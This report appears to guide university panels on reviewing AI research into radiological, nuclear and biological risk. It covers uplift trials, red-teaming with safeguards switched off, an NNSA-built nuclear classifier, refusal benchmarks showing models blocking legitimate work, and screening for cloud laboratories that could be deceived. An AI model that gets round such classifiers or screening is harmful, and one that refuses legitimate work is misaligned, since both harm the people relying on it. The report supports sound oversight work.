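The main barrier to a radiological or nuclear weapon is getting the material. An AI model can't supply it, and a computer design doesn't help anyone make it in an ordinary laboratory. In biology, by contrast, a scientist can order DNA made from a sequence, and a successful organism then reproduces.

The main US security rule for radioactive sources is part 37 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in March 2013. According to NRC's *10 CFR Part 37*, it covers the quantities that pose the most risk, which the International Atomic Energy Agency calls Category 1 and Category 2, and shipments of small amounts of used reactor fuel. eCFR's *§ 37.1 Purpose* applies the rule to any licensee with an "aggregated" quantity in either category, so a collection of smaller sources can qualify.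 According to the headings at eCFR, licensees must investigate the backgrounds of people who seek access and protect the material in use and in transit. Separate rules protect the uranium and plutonium that someone could use in a bomb.

Controls on access to radioactive sources reduce the risk that a model adds, because better instructions are of little use to someone who cannot obtain a source. The model adds more risk if it helps someone get past those controls, for example by making it easier to deceive a supplier or avoid an inspection.

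Any added risk is also hard to measure because attacks are rare. The historical data in a 2026 study of AI uplift include only 42 radiological plots in which someone apparently intended to release material. Three led to actual use, and none caused 100 or more casualties.

### A trial that found radiological uplift

The same study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), produced a result that seems to contradict the argument about material. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues tested an unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards. They recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to play attackers and write plans. One group used only public tools such as a search engine, and another used the model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on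 a second day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology was the least concerning area.

Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, which was testing its own model and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. But an appendix describes the result as "slightly above" the threshold, and the discussion emphasises plans written from scratch, although the standard also required improvement in revised plans.

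Nobody carried out any of the plans. The experts also rated each stage as if the earlier stages had succeeded, so when they judged how an attacker would use the material, they had to assume the attacker already had it. Obtaining the material is the main obstacle to a radiological weapon, and the ratings for every later stage leave it out.

The experts did take the obstacle into account when they rated whole plans. On average, the technical experts gave the model-assisted radiological plans a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with a historical rate of about 7%. But this comparison is with past plots, not with plans written without the model. The gap may partly reflect the experts' optimism, since they also rated the chemical plans above the historical rate for mass casualties, even though the model gave no material uplift in chemistry.

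In the nuclear part of the study, participants planned how to obtain and smuggle nuclear material, not how to design a weapon. The technical experts gave the assisted plans an 8% chance of success. The researchers compared this with a rate of about 17%, based on four of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers in which the material was not recovered. That rate is also uncertain because it leaves out undiscovered thefts.

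Amazon added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest.

A university panel should not exempt radiological projects just because the material is hard to get. It should spend most of its time on whether the project makes the material easier to get, and give less weight to help with later stages unless someone likely to misuse the work already has access to a radioactive source.

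### Information that is secret from the start

US law treats information about nuclear weapons differently from information about biological and chemical weapons. Information usually becomes secret only when the government decides to classify it, but under the Atomic Energy Act, some nuclear information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. According to *Security Classification of Information*, it dates from 1946, when Congress continued the strict controls of the wartime bomb programme and named the protected information Restricted Data.

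The current definition of Restricted Data, given in the entry of that name on Kris Yotam's wiki, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy. It excludes information that the government has removed from the category. It doesn't mention ordinary radioactive sources, so help with a radiological weapon would generally fall outside it.

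Using only public sources is not necessarily a defence. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson describe a 1979 case in which the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb based on interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger came from putting certain concepts together for the first time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. The case is relevant to language models because they also combine scattered public facts.

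The government has rarely classified information that private people produced. Secrecy News called one uranium-enrichment process the only example, then corrected this after an official recalled at least one more. Zhang and Henderson add the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976.

The ordinary steps of a safety test could expose a university to liability under the Atomic Energy Act. A tester who asks a model to design a weapon might produce Restricted Data, then communicate it by saving the answer in a shared folder or attaching it to an application. The Act makes it a crime to communicate, receive or tamper with such data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. An honest tester has no such intent, but Zhang and Henderson point out that the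 judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to take "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the information could do harm. By the same reasoning, a company's own warnings about nuclear risk might count against it.

The legal risk is uncertain, since the 1979 ruling does not bind other courts and Zhang and Henderson cite no case about an AI model. But it is serious enough that a panel should not approve tests of nuclear weapon design until the university's lawyers have consulted the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons programme.

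Release plans also matter. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if people can extract Restricted Data from a model's published weights, the weights might be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters what users see, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. Large companies can talk to the government privately, but smaller developers have no clear process for this, and most universities would be in the same position. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds and publish guidance. They also question whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct it.

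Even with legal permission, private testers would need classified knowledge to tell a workable design from a convincing mistake, and the correct answers would themselves be secret. OpenAI accepts in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Useful tests therefore need a government partner that can supply the questions, judge the answers and provide a secure place to work.

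### Tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration

That partner has been the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and preventing their spread. Its work with Anthropic began in April 2024 and became public that November. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" to support such tests (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

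NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude models in a secure setting. Anthropic's account of this work does not include the results. Anthropic has published figures for the classifier it built afterward, which sorts nuclear conversations into concerning and harmless ones. It built the classifier from a list of warning signs that NNSA wrote and could share with people who lack access to classified information.

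Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier without using customers' conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

Those three figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have nearly a one-in-ten chance of passing all 80 without an error. Harmful conversations are rare in real use, so most alarms could be false, as with the screening questionnaire.

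Anthropic found false alarms when it applied the classifier to a share of real traffic. Some came from conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second system identified as harmless by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gives no error rate for real conversations.

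NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts on the artificial prompts, which makes these figures more credible than a company's unverified claim. People outside the partnership can't easily repeat the check without the warning signs and the prompts. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, so other developers could at least try it.

Outside experts disagree about the arrangement. Digi24's *Guvernul SUA se teme că AI-ul ar putea crea o armă nucleară*, a Romanian account of interviews by the magazine *WIRED*, reports two views from 2025. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists was not very worried about the models of the time but thought caution sensible because they might change a lot in five years. He welcomed the cooperation, though he noted that secrecy requires a lot of trust in the people who decide what the classifier should catch. Heidy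 Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute questioned whether largely unregulated companies should get access to such sensitive information.

The government is testing AI models more widely, but the results are no easier to check. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the testing framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or confirm that a company took part.

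### What developers publish

Developers have published much less about radiological and nuclear risk than about biology. In 2024 OpenAI asked nine radiological and nuclear specialists to probe a version of its o1 model that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. In April 2025 OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risk a research category, a label for dangers that could be severe but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* counts all four CBRN hazards as systemic risks, but defines its two higher capability levels only by biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it is still working out how a model might contribute to nuclear or radiological harm.

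The weapons headings in Anthropic's system cards have narrowed. The 2025 card for the Claude 4 models had a section on radiological and nuclear risks, and the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has headings and thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may still be testing its models for nuclear risks, since the results could be classified or appear elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues list Amazon's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as covering all four hazards.

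A test with "nuclear" in its name may not measure a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave language models 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Policy choices varied with the model, the subject and, in escalation scenarios, the country the model was advising. These results are useful to a government considering a model's advice in a crisis, but they don't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

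There appears to be no public evidence on how much any current model would help someone design a nuclear explosive. The people best placed to find out may not be allowed to publish, so a panel should not treat the lack of evidence as reassurance or as a sign that they found something alarming.

### An invented case: looking for stolen sources

In this invented case, a university group wants to train a model on readings from roadside radiation detectors to tell stolen sources from harmless causes, such as patients who have recently had nuclear medicine. The existing software detects 99% of test sources but raises 200 alarms a week, and officers have time to check only 60. The new model would detect 97% and raise 50 alarms a week.

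With the new model, officers could check every alarm and find 97% of the stolen sources that pass a detector. Without it, they will find only about 30% if they choose at random which of the 200 alarms to check. The model looks slightly worse only if the panel ignores how many alarms the officers can check.

The benefit is large, but a list of the test sources that the model missed would show what the detectors overlook. The panel lets the group publish the overall detection rate but restricts the list to the agency that runs the detectors. It also asks for a trial alongside the existing software, because a model that works on old readings may do worse on new ones.

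### What a radiation safety committee can add

Members of a university's radiation safety committee can tell an AI panel whether a source is hard to obtain, whether a predicted dose is plausible and what harm would realistically follow. In the invented case, they might have been the first to ask how many alarms the officers could check. The radiation safety officer can also find out whether anyone on the project has access to sources, which matters when the panel considers the risk from insiders. The committee may also be the best body on campus to judge the consequences of an error in safety-critical software.

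The committee is much less useful for other questions. Its members usually know how to use radioactive material safely but not how someone would design a bomb, and they can't decide whether an answer is Restricted Data. They may know nothing about training data or model weights. They also can't stop a purely computational project unless the university gives them that authority. The AI panel should therefore invite one or two members as advisers but make the decision itself.

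These questions can guide the discussion:

1. Is the concern dispersal, a nuclear explosive, a dangerous mistake, or more than one of these?
2. Could the project help someone obtain material, recruit an insider, or avoid an inspection or a detector?
3. Will the system have access to records of where sources are, who can reach them or how the university protects them?
4. Could any prompt, dataset or output contain Restricted Data? If so, who has consulted the Department of Energy?
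5. If a test produces a worrying answer about weapon design, does the team know to stop, make no copies and call the university's lawyers rather than send the answer to the panel?
6. If the team relies on a developer's safety claim, does the claim rest on a radiological or nuclear test, and who outside the company has seen the results?
7. If the software gives a wrong dose or a false reading, who will notice before anyone is hurt?

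## Reviewing tests of dangerous capabilities

A test of whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon can itself create hazards. The testers write dangerous questions, collect the model's answers and record which answers are right. They often switch off some of the model's safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Some tests also involve members of the public or laboratory work.

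The Amazon study that found radiological uplift shows how much hazardous information one test can produce. Gupta and colleagues collected attack plans, experts' ratings of those plans, and 6,829 conversations with the model. A terrorist would probably learn more from these records than from most projects a university panel reviews.

The study's effect on its participants is also worth considering. Each received about a page on an imagined attacker's life, radicalisation and motives, then wrote a plan in the first person during a six-hour session. The paper doesn't mention IRB approval, although the study may have had it.

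### Four kinds of test

| Test | What the testers do | What it can show | What needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Ask the model fixed questions with known answers | What the model knows and how well it reasons | Questions, answer key and correct responses |
| Expert red-teaming | Let specialists probe the model for dangerous help | That a dangerous answer is possible | Transcripts and any ways round safeguards |
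| Agent task | Give the model software tools and a job to finish | Whether it can do computer-based work by itself | Whatever the model produces |
| Trial with people | Compare people who have the model with people who don't | Uplift | Participants, materials and transcripts |

Question sets are cheap and easy to repeat, but they are weak evidence of what a person could do with the model. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it and the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves, but novices using models scored only 28%. The novices may have used older models, but they probably also failed to use them effectively. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which presents a newer test of planning for DNA work, acknowledges that the test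 does not measure whether a model's help improves results in the laboratory.

Red-teaming can prove that a model is able to give a dangerous answer but, as Gupta and colleagues point out, it does not show whether people in general do better with the model than without it.

Agent tasks matter more as agents improve. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's test of whether coding agents can recreate published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers withhold details of their tools to prevent misuse. If an agent recreates one of these tools, the testers will have a working copy of something its developer chose not to release.

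Researchers can also move an agent task from a computer into a laboratory. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a laboratory robot ran scripts that a language model had written, and all three attempts to assemble DNA succeeded. A panel that has approved a test on a computer should require a new application before anyone runs it in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outscore 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Nobody knew whether a beginner could turn the model's knowledge into laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this question.

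The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques and randomly divided them into two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

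Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher or written protocols. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. There were some signs that the language models helped, however. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the language-model group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

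Advarra's institutional review board approved the protocol and every amendment. Participants gave written consent, took biosafety training and could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. The acknowledgments mention an institutional biosafety committee, but the paper doesn't describe the committee's decisions.

The researchers kept the biological risk low by using substitutes. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and the bacterium and the virus both belonged to Risk Group 1. The last task used harmless RNA unrelated to the other tasks. Participants practised separate steps and never combined them into one procedure. These precautions make the trial less informative about a real attempt, in which someone would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory.

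The closest thing to a misuse review was the work of an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the study's design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two funders each had a seat on it, including the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the study's design or implementation, but they don't say the same of the decision to publish. A university should keep funders out of that decision.

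### Why the interval matters

So few people finished that the main comparison depends on only nine of them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62.

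If 10 out of 100 novices would complete a task without AI, the central estimate implies that about 14 would complete it with AI. The interval runs from about 7 to 26, so language models could have hindered the novices or more than doubled the number of successes. On this evidence, a panel could not clear these models if its rule was to restrict any model that doubled a novice's chances, nor could it restrict them if it required proof of uplift.

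The upper end of the interval is still useful. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. Even a large effect might raise the overall risk by less than it raised success in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

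The word "uplift" can mislead because it implies a positive effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the AI system, the outcome, the people and the comparison instead. For example, Hong and colleagues estimated the effect of mid-2025 language models on novices' completion of laboratory tasks, compared with internet access alone. An applicant who cannot specify all four probably hasn't finished designing the test.

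### Would newer models help more?

As of mid-November 2026, there appeared to be no published trial in which novices used 2026 models in a laboratory. The best available evidence is a reanalysis of the 2025 trial by researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that develops biosecurity tests.

For the DNA task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports from participants' notebooks that only 29 people in the language-model group had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so success at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%. This is about twice the rate implied by the original records, which suggested that 56 people had asked for the right materials and so made a lack of practical skill seem to be the main obstacle.

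The language models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial might well find more uplift, but the reanalysis can't show how much, since people with correct advice may still fail at the laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues list an earlier study in which language models made 57 novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, a far larger effect than Hong and colleagues estimated in the laboratory.

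In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against treating inexperience as a safeguard, because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill that scientists usually learn from a mentor, but most people in both groups failed the DNA and virus tasks.

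### Which committee sees what

Whether an IRB reviews a test depends on how US rules define human-subjects research. The federal Common Rule covers such research when a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates it, according to the Social Security Administration's website. A test of an AI model can easily meet the rule's definition of research, which Marshall University quotes as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge.

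The definition of a human subject is harder to meet. As Stanford University's *Human Subject* (2021) sets out, a subject is "a living individual about whom" an investigator does one of two things:

- obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses them;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information or identifiable samples.

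Interaction includes ordinary communication, according to FindLaw's copy of a rule with older wording.

A language model is not a living individual, so a team that only questions a model and studies its answers usually has no human subjects. Many other cases depend on whom the information is about. An expert who marks the model's answers is providing information about the model. If the team also tests experts to compare their scores with the model's, it is collecting information about the experts, who probably become subjects. A project that uses customers' conversations may also fall under the rule if the team can identify the customers. The IRB should decide doubtful cases, because the team has an interest in avoiding a review.

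| Test | IRB review? | IBC review? | Is either committee charged with judging misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers questions | Usually not | No | No |
| Experts probe a model, and the team studies only the model | Often not | No | No |
| Novices write plans with and without a model | Yes | No | No |
| Novices do laboratory work with engineered organisms | Yes | Usually | No |

The table applies only where federal conditions or the institution's own policy apply. Hong and colleagues list no federal funder, so the Common Rule may not have required the IRB approval they obtained.

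The IRB protects participants. It can ask whether writing an attack plan might distress them, but it should not weigh the long-range effects of the findings. The IBC reviews the biological materials and the laboratory. An IRE considers misuse, but a trial with harmless substitutes would probably fall outside the federal definitions it uses. A team that chooses safer materials can therefore reduce the chance that anyone reviews the information its test will produce, so the AI panel should review every test of dangerous capabilities, including those that involve no people and no laboratory.

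### Keeping test content safe

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example of how to hold hazardous test content. It describes 107 tasks that measure whether AI agents refuse dangerous biological requests and accept legitimate ones. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks, adapting 61 from published research and inventing 46 that conceal a hazard.

Access to the full set is restricted. The public version contains two examples, one of each kind, each with the request and a short description. In the dangerous example, someone has to examine an attached file to find the hazard, because little of it is apparent from the request alone. Outsiders can see what the tasks look like, but they can't repeat the test without permission.

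Even when a team restricts access to its test, outside companies may have received the content. Testing a commercial model normally sends the questions and files to the supplier's computers. Wintermute and colleagues used models from four companies and ran each task three times on 16 combinations of model and software, for a total of 5,136 runs. The panel should find out how long each supplier keeps the questions and files and whether it may use them for training. Training on the questions would also spoil the test, because a later model might reproduce answers from its training data.

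Answers usually need more protection than questions, because an answer that an expert has marked correct is a set of checked instructions, while a question may reveal only what worries the testers. The team should store the two separately, give access only to named people and log who opens each file. It should also set a date for deleting transcripts that nobody needs. Any design or working tool that a test produces needs the same protection.

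Before a test starts, the panel should ask:

1. What decision will the result inform, and which result would change that decision?
2. Could a harmless substitute answer the same question?
3. Which safeguards will the team switch off, who will be able to use that version of the model, and when will their access end?
4. If people take part, has the IRB decided whether they are subjects? What might they learn that they could misuse?
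5. Are there enough participants to detect an effect that would matter, even if success rates turn out lower than expected?
6. Who will hold the questions, answers and transcripts, and what will the AI supplier keep?
7. What finding would make the team stop, and whom would it tell?

### Secrecy and outside checks

If a developer keeps all its test content secret, nobody else can tell whether the questions were too easy or the experts marked the answers badly. Published reports do not supply the missing information. Gupta and colleagues cite McCaslin and colleagues (2025), who proposed standard criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests and found that no single model report satisfied them.

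The reanalysis of the 2025 trial is good evidence for giving outsiders more than a summary. The published figures made practical skill look like the main obstacle in the DNA task, and only people with access to the notebooks and transcripts could see how often the models' advice was at fault. Sharing those records with a few specialists was enough to reveal this. The specialists were not entirely outsiders, however, since teams at SecureBio and RAND had also helped design and run the trial.

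Reviewers can make some checks without seeing hazardous content. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and they published their code. Readers can therefore see that the team lowered the threshold for success in the virus task after the trial ended, but before it knew which group would benefit. A team can also publish a digital fingerprint of its question set in advance, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. An inspector can later check it to confirm that the team used the same questions.

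Secrecy is easier to justify for some tests than others. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks on interpreting routine laboratory data, which a developer would have little safety reason to hide. There is more reason to hide a set of verified answers about dangerous pathogens, because one leak could do lasting harm.

Governments can check some claims on the public's behalf. The AI Security Institute shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments. This informs the people who can act on a result, but everyone else has to trust what they say about it. Funding from AI companies can also compromise a tester's independence. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in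 commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab tests those companies' models, it should say who chose the tests and whether a company can delay the results.

For most tests, the team should withhold the answers, transcripts and most of the questions, publish the methods and overall results, and give at least one outside group full access in a secure setting. Someone besides the developer should help choose that group. The developer should be able to remove hazardous details from the group's report, but not its conclusions. Tests of nuclear capabilities need a different arrangement, because the government may have to control who sees the content.

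Overall results are usually safe to publish, but a detailed breakdown may not be. Wintermute and colleagues found that refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a concealed hazard. Scientists and developers can learn from these figures that the safeguards both block legitimate work and miss concealed hazards. A list of the dangerous requests that each model accepted would be much more useful to an attacker.

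Publication also brings a risk of overclaiming. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far the results of biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk, and a press release can easily skip that distance. Before the team publishes, the panel should ask:

1. Which details do readers need to check the conclusion, and which would mainly help someone cause harm?
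2. Do the results show where a model is most reliable or which safeguards fail? If so, has the developer had time to fix the problem?
3. Does the report give the model's version, the safeguards in use, the number of participants, the comparison group and the interval around each estimate?
4. Does the summary claim more than the test can support, for example by turning "no significant difference" into "no uplift"?
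5. Who outside the developer has seen the full content, who paid them, and may they publish a disagreement?
6. Which models does the result apply to, and when will someone repeat the test on newer ones?

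## Reviewing AI systems that plan or run laboratory work

When an AI system sends instructions to a laboratory, a project that began on a computer starts to involve physical material, and the existing committees regain authority over it. A biosafety committee can ask what organism the project alters, and a radiation safety committee can refuse a proposed use. The July 2026 federal policy also applies to this work, even if the idea came from computation. But the committees' forms are designed for a protocol that a named scientist wrote, understands and will follow.

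### Cloud laboratories, self-driving laboratories and agents

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. The customer sends instructions and either ships samples or chooses materials the provider has in stock. Robots and technicians do the work and return the data. At a Strateos facility described by The Guardian, magnetic conveyor belts carry samples to robot arms. According to the OPCW, cloud laboratories run day and night and sell access by subscription, through institutions or per use.

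There are not many cloud labs. The OPCW cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations. A forum post, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, warns that exaggerating the risk could alienate people whose help biosecurity needs.

In a self-driving laboratory, software decides which experiment to run, robots run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. People still set the aim and the range of possible experiments. A self-driving laboratory can also be a cloud laboratory, which changes who can use the facility.

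An AI agent can make those decisions or act as the customer. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an agent that helps a scientist write a protocol in plain language. The agent can then submit a single task, a protocol or a series of experiments without the scientist running any programs.

### Where someone can stop a request

| Stage | What happens | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|
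| Aim | A person gives the agent a goal and limits | The person, or a committee that must approve the project |
| Design | The agent proposes a molecule, a sequence or an experiment | A model trained to refuse, or a scientist who reads the design |
| Ordering | The agent or a person orders materials | Purchasing staff, or a supplier that checks the customer and the order |
| Submission | The agent sends a protocol to the laboratory | The laboratory's checks on identity and permitted methods |
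| Preparation | Software checks the steps, and staff or robots load the materials | The software, or a technician who notices a problem |
| Run | Equipment carries out the experiment | An operator, or a safety device that works without the software |
| Next round | The agent reads the results and makes a new plan | A limit on further work, or a person who must approve changes |

Many of the automatic checks prevent laboratory accidents but would not detect misuse. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulation that rejects a run if a container would overflow, a robot would hit something or two reagents could react dangerously. According to *Safe-SDL* (2026), platforms such as Emerald Cloud Lab compare commands with authorised experiment definitions. A harmful experiment could pass both checks if its steps were ordinary and someone had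 authorised it.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (July 2026), a plan from researchers who want to connect autonomous laboratories, described screening between digital design and physical work as "largely voluntary". The White House's November screening policy covers purchases of synthetic DNA and synthesis equipment, but not the experiments that follow.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a further check in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). When an agent asks a cloud laboratory to make a sequence, a separate AI system would predict what the sequence does instead of only comparing it with known threats. A worrying prediction would halt the order and alert human reviewers at the institution. The researchers acknowledge that someone might deceive the screening system or use equipment it does not cover. A university should therefore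 also control what its own agents may request.

### An invented case: one experiment, three organisations

In this invented case, an AI agent at a university designs 40 versions of an enzyme that breaks down plastic. A supplier makes the DNA. A commercial cloud laboratory in another state puts it into a harmless strain of bacteria and measures how well each enzyme works. The university receives NIH money for recombinant research, but the cloud laboratory receives none.

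The university's IBC has the clearest responsibility, because the university sponsors the research and the NIH Guidelines do not bind the cloud laboratory. The IBC will find it hard to inspect a building in another state, so it should ask the laboratory's safety staff to confirm in writing the containment level, staff training and waste arrangements. The two organisations should also agree who will report an accident to NIH.

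The supplier sees only the sequences, the cloud laboratory sees only the protocol, and the university knows the aim but may never read the protocol. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) presents software that checks a whole workflow for biological, chemical, shipping and waste problems. The software is a proof of concept from a hackathon and does not show that such screening is reliable. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) can review the whole workflow more simply by asking for the designs, the order and the protocol together.

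An AI agent cannot be the principal investigator. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) points out that an AI system cannot lose its job or its licence, accept legal liability or compensate anyone. King, who built early robot scientists, thinks it is too simple to blame whoever pressed the final button. He would assign responsibility according to who controlled the action, who could have foreseen the risk, who could have prevented the harm and who had a formal duty.

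Tomašev and colleagues expect most existing liability rules to carry over to AI agents, provided that records show which person or AI system took each action and why. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* describes accountability as unsettled when agents act across institutions. Tomašev and colleagues' view is more convincing for an agent that works inside one university. In the invented case, the three organisations would need to agree in a contract who is accountable.

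The university names the project's lead professor as the person responsible, because she can cancel orders and stop runs. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) asks her to explain the protocol without the agent's help. If she can't, someone who can explain it should join the project before it begins.

Because the bacterial strain is harmless, the work may be exempt or require only a notice to the IBC. After the first round, the agent proposes three changes:

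- It wants to test 12 more versions of the same enzyme. The plan allowed up to 60, so the work continues.
- It wants to grow 15 litres of the bacteria. The university must have a biological safety officer on its IBC for engineered cultures above 10 litres, so the software holds the request until the officer has reviewed it.
- It wants to move the gene into a Risk Group 2 bacterium that releases more of the enzyme. This would usually need the IBC's approval before the work starts.

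The last change could, within seconds, turn a project that requires only notification into one that requires full review, and a busy professor might not notice. The university should therefore list what the agent may vary, such as the enzyme version and the temperature, and have the software block everything else. This is easier than predicting every change an agent might propose.

If the cloud laboratory were abroad, the university would also need to check export controls. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm arms control research institute, warns that cloud laboratories make these controls harder to apply and wants governments to give providers more guidance.

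### When the user needs less skill

The OPCW's working group found that the need for practical skill, such as in correcting failed reactions and scaling up, has long limited illicit production of highly toxic chemicals. Automated laboratories provide more help than planning software alone because they can improve reaction conditions after each attempt. Remote access may also let people with little practical experience use advanced laboratories.

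Automation changes where signs of misuse appear. A government that monitors purchases of chemicals and equipment may learn little about someone who uses a remote laboratory, because the provider holds the materials. The OPCW expects more of the evidence to be digital, such as irregular computing workloads or sensitive tasks sent to remote services. Providers would need to keep logs and control who can submit experiments.

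The 2025 trial with 153 novices is only partly reassuring because its participants did the laboratory work themselves. It does not show what a novice could achieve by sending instructions to skilled staff and robots. But cloud laboratories do not remove every practical obstacle. King considers them best for procedures built from established operations, and less suitable for work that needs improvisation or expert manual skill. Shipping unstable or regulated materials is also difficult. A panel should list the practical steps the provider would take over and ask which would otherwise have stopped an unskilled user.

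### Keeping human approval meaningful

King's main concern is a system that combines knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical work. He recommends several layers of protection, including:

- human authorisation of high-risk experiments;
- logs that investigators can use to reconstruct what happened;
- physical interlocks that work independently of the AI system;
- dual-use review by the institution;
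- restrictions on what the system can buy or synthesise by itself.

An interlock is a device that prevents a dangerous action, for example by cutting power to a heater when it gets too hot. It should be independent of the control software, because a software fault or an intruder could change both the temperature setting and the reading on the screen. The logs also need evidence from outside the agent. For example, a balance reading that shows the liquid arrived is stronger evidence than a record that software ordered a pump to dispense 100 microlitres.

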